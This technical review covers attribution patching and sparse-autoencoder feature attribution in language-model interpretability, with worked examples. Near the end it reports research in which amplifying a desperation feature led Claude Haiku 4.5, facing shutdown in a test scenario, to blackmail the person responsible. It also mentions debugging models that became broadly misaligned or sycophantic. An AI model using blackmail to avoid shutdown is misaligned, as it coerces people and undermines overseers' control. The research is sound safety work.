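A forward pass on each input gives $a$ and $a'$ for every activation. One backward pass from the logit difference gives all the gradients, because backpropagation computes them on its way to the earlier layers. Estimating each activation's effect then takes only subtraction and multiplication.

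A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take 120,000 forward passes, so Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster. For the 8,704 ablations of image tokens in Gemma 3 4B, the same arithmetic gives a speedup of about 2,000 times, or half that if the ablations reuse stored results.

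The estimates also add up within a layer, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position. Real contributions may not add up this way. Scores from different layers shouldn't be added, because a later head may pass on the effect of an earlier one.

With a replacement value of zero, the formula becomes gradient times input:

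$$\hat C_{\text{zero}} = a\cdot\nabla m(a)$$

This needs no second input, so one forward and one backward pass are enough. Nanda applied it to attention weights and quickly found many of the heads that matter for the indirect-object task. But without a contrasting sentence, the results also include heads that help establish that the next word should be a name.

The replacement value can be an average, with $\bar a$ in place of $a'$. For their ablations, Wang and colleagues averaged activations over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name a head is carrying but keeps the information that it is carrying a name. They had found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the average value.

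The gradient can also come from the contrasting run, as in most of Nanda's experiments. If $\tilde m$ is the logit difference on that run as a function of the same activation, the estimate is

$$\hat C_{\text{restore}} = (a - a')\cdot\nabla \tilde m(a')$$

The activation difference is the same, but this formula estimates the effect of restoring the original value in the contrasting run. The two estimates can disagree because their gradients are inaccurate, or because removing and restoring the activation have different effects.

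### A one-variable example

Suppose the logit difference depends on one activation through

$$m(a) = 2a + 0.5a^2$$

with $a = 1$ on the original run and a replacement value of 0. Ablation lowers the logit difference from 2.5 to 0, so the true contribution is 2.5. The gradient is $2 + a$, which is 3 at the original value, so the linear estimate is $(1 - 0)\times 3 = 3$, or 20% too high. With the gradient at the replacement value, the estimate is 2, which is 20% too low. The slope rises steadily from 2 to 3 between the two points, and neither end represents the whole interval.

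Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give the general form of the error. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $m$ at $a$,

$$\underbrace{m(a') - m(a)}_{\text{true change}} - \underbrace{\delta\cdot\nabla m(a)}_{\text{estimated change}} = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \text{remainder}$$

In the example, $\delta = -1$ and the second derivative is 1, so the quadratic term is 0.5. This term is the entire error, since the estimated change is −3 and the true change is −2.5.

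The quadratic term shrinks quickly as the change gets smaller. If the replacement value is 0.5 instead of 0, the true contribution is 1.375 and the estimate is 1.5. Halving the change cuts the error to a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.125, and lowers the relative error from 20% to 9%. The linear estimate should therefore work best for components whose activations change little between the two inputs.

### Where the estimate is close and where it is poor

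Nanda compared the estimates with real activation patching on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They were close for the outputs of individual heads and for each head's attention pattern and query, key and value vectors. (Queries and keys determine how strongly a head attends to each token, and values carry the information it moves.) The estimates were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer, but good for the outputs of the other MLP layers and of whole attention layers.

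The first MLP in GPT-2 small seems to act as an extension of the word embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. Changing its output therefore amounts to replacing one word with another, and there may be no meaningful path of small steps from "John" to "Mary" for a gradient to follow.

With the residual stream, the change is large and the normalisation before each sublayer makes matters worse. Suppose the residual stream is the vector (1, 0) on the original run and (0, 1) on the contrasting run, and the logit difference is the first number minus the second after normalisation to length 1. Patching takes it from 1 to −1, a contribution of 2. The gradient at (1, 0) is (0, −1). Its first entry is 0 because making the vector longer or shorter has no effect after normalisation. The estimate is

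$$\big[(1,0)-(0,1)\big]\cdot(0,-1) = 1$$

which is half the true value. Nanda suggests treating the normalisation factor as a constant during the backward pass. The gradient is then (1, −1) and the estimate is exactly 2. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, examined this correction in a similar toy model. It generally helped when the two vectors were more than 60 degrees apart, but often made the estimate worse when they were closer together.

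Ablating an image token at some layer replaces the entire residual-stream vector at that position, and attribution patching's estimate was least accurate for this kind of intervention in GPT-2 small. A single image token among 256 may influence the answer less than a name in a short sentence does, so experiments on vision-language models are needed to measure the error there.

A linear estimate also can't capture an effect that requires two changes at once. If a head needs one signal in its query and another in its key, and the contrasting run lacks both, restoring only one has no effect. Actually patching one activation at a time misses this effect too. Nanda therefore advises choosing two inputs that differ in a single feature, and expects the estimates to be better near the output, where fewer nonlinear steps remain.

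Redundancy causes a different kind of disagreement between attribution patching and real patching. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name mover heads, other heads that had been nearly inactive began to copy the name. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so real patching would give the original head only about 30% of its usual score. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, so it may miss this compensation and can give the head a high score. That score overestimates the effect of removing the head alone, but it correctly identifies a head that was contributing to the answer.

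### Edge attribution patching

Two heads can both matter whether or not one acts through the other, so Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test for that connection. It changes the signal a later component receives from an earlier one, while the other components still receive the original. Each such connection is called an edge. Patching every edge separately is even slower than patching every component, because the number of edges grows with the number of pairs of components.

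Nanda had already sketched a gradient version, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned it into a search method called edge attribution patching. For an edge from component $u$ to a later component $v$, the estimated contribution is

$$\hat C_{u\to v} = (a_u - a_u')\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}$$

Here $a_u$ and $a_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and contrasting runs, and $x_v$ is the input to $v$. The gradient includes only effects that pass through $v$. Because $x_v$ is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, a small change to any of them changes $x_v$ by the same amount. The same gradient at $v$ therefore applies to every edge into $v$, and one backward pass computes the gradients for the whole network.

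According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), attribution patching replaces one forward pass per edge with a small constant number of passes. It still requires a dot product for every edge. Kramár and colleagues calculate that these dot products take more compute than the passes in the language model Pythia 2.8B, even when each MLP layer counts as a single component.

Syed and colleagues averaged the absolute scores over many pairs of inputs and kept the highest-scoring edges. They compared the result with ACDC, the search method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC works through the network, patching each edge rather than estimating its effect, and discards those that have little effect on the output. On one task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

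The comparison covered three tasks: finding the indirect object, completing the documentation of a Python function and choosing a number greater than a given one. Researchers had already worked out a circuit for each task, meaning the set of components and edges responsible for the behaviour. For each method, Syed and colleagues plotted the share of the known circuit's edges it recovered against the share of other edges it wrongly included. Edge attribution patching did best on two tasks. On the remaining one, ACDC did better when it used the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities move from the original ones.

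Edge attribution patching can't use divergence from the original output as its measure when it takes the gradient at the original run. The divergence is zero there and can't be negative, so the original run is a minimum and every gradient is zero. The logit difference doesn't have this problem.

The method found the right edges but estimated their effects inaccurately. On the Python task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the effects measured by real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$). Syed and colleagues infer from the best-fitting line's slope of 0.531 that the estimates are too large by a factor of about two, but this is doubtful. With an ordinary least-squares fit and an $R^2$ of 0.27, the slope would be 0.52 even if the two sets of scores had equal spread, so random scatter could explain nearly all of the gap between 0.531 and 1.

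They found clear overestimates for several edges that start at the word embeddings. As they moved one of these edges gradually from its original to its contrasting value, the logit difference changed steeply at first and then levelled off, and the gradient captured only the steep part. They suggest that a mixture of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* explains the good results by noting that a search depends more on how the edges rank than on the size of their scores. A known circuit is also an imperfect standard for judging the results, since people may have missed some of its edges. On the Python task, Syed and colleagues got better results when they used the estimates to discard some edges and then ran ACDC on the rest than when they used the estimates alone.

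### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

When attribution patching is used to choose which components to test with real patching, false negatives are more serious than false positives, because testing will catch an unimportant component with a high score, but an important one with a very low score may never be tested. Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found two common causes and called their corrected method AtP\*.

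The first is saturated attention. The softmax turns a head's attention scores into weights, and when a weight is near 0 or 1, small changes in its score have almost no effect. A large change can still shift the weight from one extreme to the other. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that a gradient near zero makes the estimate small even when the activation matters a lot.

If only one token's score changes, its attention weight is $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the score relative to the other tokens. Suppose patching lowers $s$ from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.878. The slope at 6 is about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is $8 \times 0.0025 = 0.02$, more than 40 times too small.

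The remedy is to compute the softmax exactly and use a linear estimate only for what follows. For a patched query or key,

$$\hat C = \sum_j \big(A_j - A_j'\big)\frac{\partial m}{\partial A_j}$$

where $A_j$ are the original attention weights that the patch affects and $A_j'$ are the weights recomputed after it. In the example, the formula uses the true drop of 0.878. Kramár and colleagues found a way to do this for all queries and keys with less computation than two forward passes.

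The second cause is cancellation. A component can raise the logit difference directly and lower it through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $5 - 4.95 = 0.05$, a tenth of the true value.

To prevent this, they repeat the backward pass once for each of the $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer. If $\hat C^{(\ell)}$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked, the corrected score is

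$$\hat c = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat C^{(\ell)}\big|$$

Suppose the model has 24 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives 5, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.05. The corrected score is $(5 + 22 \times 0.05)/23 \approx 0.27$. This is still below the true 0.5 but over five times the uncorrected estimate, so the component is more likely to be tested. Because the score averages absolute values, it doesn't show whether the component supports the target token or the comparison token.

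Three neurons in Pythia 12B were among the worst false negatives before this correction. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if indirect effects cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

Kramár and colleagues compared methods by counting the forward passes needed to find and check the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching needed fewer than the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of components. AtP\* reduced the number of passes needed to find every important component on individual pairs of prompts. For attention components in Pythia 12B, on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. When they accepted finding 90% of the important components, the remaining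 false negatives were a small minority.

Repeating the backward pass helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations tended to differ between prompts. In that setting they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components, and plain attribution patching for neurons. For whole layers they recommend real patching if there are few enough to test. AtP\* was also noticeably worse at predicting the effect of restoring activations on the indirect-object task, and they could not satisfactorily explain why.

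Neither correction guarantees that the estimates catch every important component, so the paper adds a statistical check. The check patches random subsets of the low-scoring components and uses the results to calculate an upper limit on the effect of any single component the estimates missed.

### How large the errors are

Kramár and colleagues evaluated the order of the scores and did not report how closely their sizes matched the true effects. Zhang and Wang measured this for plain attribution patching. For each of 14 combinations of model and task, they took the five components with the largest true effects and divided the average error of their estimates by the range of true effects:

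| Model | Indirect object | Greater number | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 18% | 44% | |
| Pythia 410M | 22% | 36% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15% | | 42% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 17% | 7% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | | | 61% |

The errors depend more on the task than on the size of the model. Factual recall was the worst task for every model tested on it and at least one other task. The contrasting inputs may partly explain this, because the indirect-object task swapped one name for another, while the other two tasks replaced a word with a random token. These figures also use the log-probability of the correct token. The logit difference might give somewhat smaller errors, because it avoids the nonlinearity of the final softmax.

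An error can change which components a search finds. One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words ranked seventh by its true effect on the indirect-object task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. A search that tested only the top 20 in that ranking would have missed it.

Zhang and Wang argue that correcting the nonlinearity nearest to the patched component, as AtP\* does for attention, can't remove most of the error. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Zhang and Wang did not include AtP\* in their comparison, so its remaining error is unknown. They instead add the quadratic term to the estimate. Other corrections average the gradient between the two inputs or, as in *RelP* (2025), replace it with coefficients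 from layer-wise relevance propagation.

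## From activations to latent features, from 2024

A high attribution score for an attention head suggests that the head affected the choice of token, but doesn't show what information it passed on. From 2024, researchers applied the same linear estimate to the latent features of sparse autoencoders, which often match recognisable concepts. The scores let them name the concepts that favoured one token over another. The value of these explanations depends on whether the scores match the effects of real ablations, and on how much of the activation the features capture.

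### The attribution of one feature

In an SAE's sum for the activation $x$ at one token position, feature $i$ supplies the term $f_i d_i$, its strength times its direction. Setting the feature to zero and keeping the rest of the sum fixed subtracts this term from $x$. The linear estimate of its contribution to the logit difference $D$ is therefore

$$\hat C_i = f_i\,\big(d_i\cdot\nabla_x D\big)$$

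By the chain rule, the dot product in brackets is the gradient of $D$ with respect to $f_i$. It measures how fast the logit difference rises as the feature gets stronger.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). A feature with direction (2, 1) and activation 3 has a dot product of $2\times0.5 + 1\times(-0.2) = 0.8$, so its attribution is $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$. If the estimate is right, ablating the feature cuts the odds of the target token over the comparison token by a factor of $e^{2.4}$, or about 11. Here is the same feature (A) with two others and an error, all with invented numbers:

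| Item | Activation | Direction | Direction · gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 3 | (2, 1) | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Feature B | 10 | (1, 2) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Feature C | 4 | (0, 1) | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Reconstruction error | | (1, −2) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Feature B is more than three times as active as feature A but has less than half of A's attribution, because B's direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. Feature C favours the comparison token. The error has no activation, so its attribution is its dot product with the gradient.

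If the replacement value is the feature's activation $f_i'$ on a contrasting input, the score uses $f_i - f_i'$ instead of $f_i$. Either way, one backward pass gives the gradient at every position, and multiplying it by the decoder matrix gives the scores of all the features. An inactive feature always scores zero when the replacement value is zero.

The estimate's error comes only from the layers after the SAE. The SAE's own threshold adds none, because the ablation sets $f_i$ directly and never reruns the encoder. Removing one feature also usually changes the residual stream much less than replacing the whole vector, which is the intervention Nanda found attribution patching estimates least accurately. The error of a linear estimate shrinks faster than the change itself, so the estimates should be more accurate for single features than for whole vectors.

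*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes an implementation problem with the reconstruction error. Programs usually compute this error as $x - \hat x$ and add it back to the reconstruction $\hat x$. The sum is then always $x$, whatever the feature values, so every feature's gradient is zero. To avoid this, the program has to treat the error as a constant during the backward pass.

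### Two prompts in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this formula on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They had trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, and they used one with about a million features for the attribution experiments. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each token.

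They normally used attribution to choose which features to ablate. For these experiments they ablated every active feature, one at a time and at each position separately, so they could also detect important features that attribution had missed.

The first prompt was 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', with "sad" as the target token and "happy" as the comparison token. Attribution and ablation gave the same top two features. One responds when somebody expresses a wish to be alone, and was active from "alone" onwards. The other responds to sadness and grief, and was active on "John feels". The model had apparently begun to infer John's mood by its middle layer, although the prompt never mentions sadness.

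Activation strength was a poorer guide. Several of the most strongly active features were active on the marker that opens every text. Among the rest, the feature for wanting to be alone again ranked first, but the next two responded to the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone".

The second prompt, "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", needed several steps of inference. The target was "Sacramento" and the comparison was "Albany", the model's most likely alternative among single-token capitals. The five features with the largest ablation effects responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The same five had the highest attributions, in a slightly different order. They would have been hard to find by activation strength, which ranked the Lakers feature 70th and the California feature 97th.

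Sacramento and Albany are both state capitals, so a feature that raised the logits of all capitals equally would cancel out of the logit difference. The capitals feature may have scored highly because the model needs both "California" and "capital" to output Sacramento, as in the AND gate described earlier.

| How features are ranked | Correlation with ablation effect, both prompts | Of its top ten, number also in the top ten by ablation effect, Sacramento prompt |
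|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.81 | 8 |
| Activation strength | 0.12 | 3 |

A correlation of 0.81 means that a straight-line fit to the attributions accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the ablation effects ($0.81^2 \approx 0.66$). A straight-line fit to activation strength accounts for about 1%. Doubling every attribution would leave the correlation at 0.81, so it doesn't show whether the attributions match the ablation effects in size.

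Templeton and colleagues also checked whether attribution identified features that mattered for this question or merely features related to its subject. They asked the model for the biggest rival of Kobe Bryant's team, with "Boston" as the target. The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest ablation effects, followed by features for rivalry, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected, because the answer doesn't depend on the state.

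The correlations come from only two prompts, and Templeton and colleagues call the Sacramento example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other comparison tokens, attribution and ablation both sometimes favoured features related to trivia questions or geography in general. The researchers suspect that these features lead the model to continue with the name of a city rather than some other phrase. Using another city as the comparison token largely cancels their effect.

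For some other prompts, the top features mostly reflected the prompt's words or the upcoming output, with no interesting steps in between. Templeton and colleagues studied only one middle layer, and they think the relevant computation in those cases happened before or after it.

Their features also respond to images, although the SAE's training data contained only text. A Golden Gate Bridge feature from their largest dictionary is active on both descriptions and photographs of the bridge. But some features were strongly active on many images regardless of content, so the researchers filtered out those that also responded to an unrelated picture. The attribution experiments used only text, so the accuracy they measured may not carry over to features at image tokens.

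### Why observed activations can't replace a gradient

Researchers often look for important features by checking which ones are active when a behaviour occurs. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that such observations generally can't determine the effect of an intervention, even to first order.

Suppose two features always have equal activations, $f_1 = f_2$, on every available prompt. The three functions

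$$D = f_1,\qquad D = f_2,\qquad D = \tfrac12(f_1+f_2)$$

then give identical outputs on all the data. If both activations are 4, setting $f_1$ to zero lowers $D$ by 4 under the first function, by 0 under the second and by 2 under the third. No statistic computed from the observed activations and outputs can tell these cases apart. The gradient with respect to $f_1$ is 1, 0 or 0.5, so it can.

Guo and colleagues tested the difference on eleven tasks, using four model-SAE pairs from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. They ablated single features, recorded the change in the log-probability of the answer, and compared how well the gradient and a linear probe, a regression fitted to the model's activations and outputs, predicted that change. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe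 in only 17% to 35%.

The probe may do worse than a coin toss partly because it reads only the last token position, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only at earlier positions.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues had ranked 39 features with a statistical test of importance based on observed activations. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the model's activations only a quarter as much. The gradient came close to predicting both results. They chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the difference but adds little evidence.

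These experiments cover far more prompts than those on Claude 3 Sonnet, but predicting the direction of an effect is easier than predicting its size. Guo and colleagues also found that sets of features chosen by attribution had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. Attribution was therefore clearly better at finding features that matter than methods that use only observed activations.

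*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) gives a less favourable result. It compared integrated gradients, gradient times input and SHAP, a method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The scores predicted the effects of inserting features better than chance, but not the effects of removing them. However, the methods attributed the output of a probe trained on SAE features rather than the language model's logits. A faithful explanation of the probe can be wrong about the model if the two use different features.

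### Sparse feature circuits

A single layer shows which concepts are present halfway through the computation, but not how they arose or what happens to them next. Marks and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. They treated each feature at each token position as a node in a graph, and did the same for each SAE's reconstruction error.

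One of the tasks Marks and colleagues used was to choose the right verb form for the subject of a sentence. After "The athlete that the managers like", the verb must be "does", not "do", although the nearest noun is plural. The contrasting input changes the number of the subject, here from "athlete" to "athletes". Each node's replacement value is its value on the contrasting input, so a feature that is equally active in both sentences scores zero. For tasks without a natural contrasting input, they used a replacement value of zero.

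They scored every node and kept those whose absolute score exceeded a threshold. They then scored the connections between the remaining nodes with a similar linear estimate. The result is a sparse feature circuit, a graph of features and errors that together account for some of the model's behaviour.

They checked the estimated node scores against real patching on 30 inputs from the "athlete" task. They tested the plain gradient and a version of integrated gradients that averages the gradient at ten equally spaced points between the two values.

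| Location of the feature or error | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| First MLP layer | Often too small | Much more accurate |
| Residual stream, early layers | Often too small | Much more accurate |
| Most other locations | Generally accurate | Accurate |

The linear approximation is weak in nearly the same places that Nanda found for whole components, perhaps because early features often represent particular words, so changing one amounts to swapping a word. Splitting the activation into features helps in the later residual stream but doesn't remove this problem.

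Integrated gradients takes more than ten times as much compute as the plain gradient in a deep network. Nodes that don't depend on each other can share a computation, but nodes in successive layers need separate ones, so the compute required grows with both the number of steps and the depth of the model. This was practical for Marks and colleagues because Pythia-70M is small.

They also tested the circuits as a whole by setting every node outside the circuit to its average value and measuring how much of the logit difference remained. They started from the third layer, because earlier features respond to specific words that may not occur in the new test sentences. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Removing only a few nodes from the full model eliminated its performance on the task.

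A circuit small enough for a person to read may not account for much of the model's behaviour. For the "athlete" task, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until only 86 nodes remained, so that they could label each one by hand. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others marked the start of the clause about the managers, and later ones promoted singular or plural verbs. This circuit accounted for only 21% of the model's performance.

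Their most practical test used short biographies. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could rely on gender alone. Attribution with a replacement value of zero gave a circuit of 67 features. A person looked at what each feature responded to and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession.

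| Accuracy on biographies balanced by gender and profession | Before | After ablating 55 features |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting profession | 61.9% | 88.5% |
| Matching gender instead | 87.4% | 54.0% |
| Predicting profession, worst group | 24.4% | 76.0% |

The classifier's output now matched the person's gender only slightly more often than chance. Ablating the 55 circuit features with the most influence on gender, chosen using labelled examples, gave the same accuracy for professions. This is strong evidence that the circuit contained the features behind the bias, but ablating them as a group doesn't show that each feature's score was the right size.

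### What the reconstruction error leaves unexplained

An accurate score for every feature still doesn't show that the features explain the model's choice, because some of the credit may belong to the reconstruction error. The error's linear attribution, with a replacement value of zero, is

$$\hat C_\varepsilon = \varepsilon\cdot\nabla_x D$$

In the example with three features, the error is the vector (1, −2) and the whole activation is (17, 25), taking the bias as zero. The error makes up less than 1% of the activation's squared length, but it accounts for 0.9 of the total attribution of 3.5, or about a quarter. This is because the error lies close to the direction of the gradient, while the features' much larger contributions to the activation partly cancel. A small reconstruction error can therefore still have a large attribution.

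In Pythia-70M, the unexplained share of the variance ranged from 1% in one MLP layer to 17% in one attention layer. Replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction at a single layer raised the model's average loss by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. In the layer with the 0.58 rise, the SAE explained 96% of the variance, yet the probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 1.8 on (geometric) average.

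The effect on the circuits was even larger. Marks and colleagues found that removing all the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, and even large circuits could no longer restore its full performance. Removing only the errors in attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

Although the model needed some of what the SAE had missed, it also needed the features. Ablating a few feature nodes destroyed its performance on the verb task, even with every error node left in place.

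An error may contain concepts that have no feature in the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in their dictionary of 34 million features. If a borough without a feature mattered for a choice of token, some of its credit would probably go to the error and some to related features, such as one for London in general. A reader who saw only the named features would then get a plausible account with an important part missing.

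Their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error. They kept this error unchanged when they clamped a feature to a new value. This is the right way to measure one feature's effect, because otherwise the ablation would also remove everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct. It also means that their correlation of 0.81 measures how well attribution predicts the features' effects, not what share of the choice the features explain.

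To support the stronger claim, researchers need to report the error's attribution alongside those of the features, or test how much of the behaviour remains when the error is removed. Marks and colleagues did both. They also noticed that the errors usually accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in better SAEs, and suggested using this share as a measure of an SAE's quality.

### Which features change behaviour when researchers steer them

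Removing a feature shows what it did on one input. Researchers also want to know which features can change a model's behaviour, so they steer the model by making a feature much stronger or weaker than usual. Templeton and colleagues typically had to push a feature beyond its highest observed value to get interesting results, often to five or ten times that value. A gradient at the original activation may be a poor guide to the effect of so large a change. Guo and colleagues found that attribution closely predicted the effects of small steering steps. Attribution was still more accurate than a probe when they steered by amounts scaled to each feature's highest observed activation.

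When the replacement value is zero, attribution is the gradient times the activation, so a feature that is inactive on a prompt has zero attribution. That feature may still have a large gradient and be very effective for steering. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore recommend using the gradient to find features that could produce a given response, and attribution to find those that did.

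They applied attribution to whole responses from an OpenAI model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of responses, each pair containing a misaligned and an acceptable response to the same prompt. For each response, they estimated how its log-probability would change if they replaced the activation's component along a feature's direction with that component's average value. They then subtracted the estimate for the acceptable response from the estimate for the misaligned one. If each response were a single token, the result would be the feature's attribution for the logit difference between the two tokens.

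They compared steering with the 100 features that scored highest on this measure to steering with the 100 whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More features in the first set made the model more or less misaligned, and their average effect was larger. The top feature in that set, which responds to outrage and inflammatory political writing, also had the strongest effect when they used it to steer the aligned model, raising misalignment by 53%. It came first again in a second experiment, on a model that too readily endorsed users' beliefs.

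A related problem is that features with similar descriptions can have very different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner of Anthropic, in *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that responded to the word "green" and promoted similar output tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature fed into later features for colour codes on web pages. When the question asked for the hexadecimal code of green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

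A feature's effect on the output passes through the later features it connects to, so Goel and colleagues tested whether those connections could predict which features would work for steering. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer when they suppressed it. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and recorded the position of the correct one, from 0 for first place to 1 for last. Random guessing would average 0.5.

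| Information about each feature | Average position of the correct feature |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| Text and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Text and its connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Adding the connections helped, but even with all the information, the correct feature often didn't rank first. Its average position of 0.355 corresponds to a rank of about 2.4 in a group of five. Ten groups are a small sample, and Anthropic presents the results as preliminary. The comparison didn't include gradient attribution, which combines the effects of all later connections on a particular prompt.

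These ten tests turned features down. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues amplified several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. The model played an assistant that faced being shut down and had found compromising information about the person responsible for the shutdown. Normally it recognised the scenario as a test and refused to take part. Amplifying only one of the features led it to blackmail, and this was also the only feature whose later connections suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it.

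## Correcting the linear estimate, 2024 to 2026

Linear attribution goes wrong when the gradient at the original input differs from the average slope between the original and replacement values. Researchers have tried to better approximate that average slope by averaging gradients along a path, changing the rules of the backward pass, or estimating how fast the gradient changes. The most recent method measures a few real effects and uses them to correct the other estimates. All the experiments in this section used text-only language models, so the errors may be larger or smaller for image tokens.

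### Averaging gradients along a path

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined edge attribution patching with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG. It moves the word vectors at the model's input in a straight line from the contrasting sentence $e'$ to the original sentence $e$, and averages the gradient at $n$ points along the way. For an edge from component $u$ to a later component $v$, the estimate is

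$$\hat C_{u\to v} = (a_u - a_u')\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}\right|_{e' + \frac{k}{n}(e-e')}$$

The change in activation is the same as in edge attribution patching, and only the gradient differs.

Averaging gradients helps with saturation because some of the points lie where the output is still changing. In the earlier saturated-attention example, patching lowered a score from 6 to −2 and the attention weight fell by 0.878, but the estimate from the gradient at the original score was a fall of only 0.02. The gradients at scores of 5, 3, 1 and −1 average 0.111. Multiplying this by the change of 8 gives 0.89, an error of about 1%.

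In tests on subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits of about 250 edges were much more faithful when found with EAP-IG than with the plain gradient, even though the plain gradient's circuit overlapped more with the one found by real activation patching. The plain gradient probably did badly because it missed one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP, where Nanda had also found the linear estimate to be poor. On the indirect-object task, a circuit found with the plain gradient contained at least 90% of the components that people had identified by hand, but its faithfulness was 0%.

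EAP-IG needs one forward and one backward pass for each point on the integration path, regardless of the number of edges. Zhang and Wang found that scoring GPT-2's 32,491 edges on 100 examples took 4.9 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the plain method. But the whole input moves along the path at once, so an edge's score also reflects changes elsewhere in the model and doesn't estimate the effect of patching that edge alone.

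To estimate the effect of one attention head, a researcher can move only that head's activation and hold everything else at its original value. With enough points along this path, the average gives the exact effect of patching the head. But every head needs its own path. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so ten points per head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and a whole task takes about 25 days on one GPU. Patching every head directly takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

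### Changing the backward pass

*RelP* keeps the low cost of attribution patching, with two forward passes and one backward pass. It replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from layer-wise relevance propagation:

$$\hat C_{\text{RelP}} = (a - a')\cdot\rho$$

The forward pass stays the same. In the backward pass, linear layers behave as usual, and fixed rules replace the gradients of nonlinear operations.

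For normalisation, the rule treats the scaling factor as a constant. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) introduced this rule because the ordinary gradient failed to preserve the total relevance. Nanda suggested the same correction for the residual stream. It suits activation patching when the two vectors have similar lengths, because swapping them then barely changes the scale. Setting a large vector to zero can change the scale considerably.

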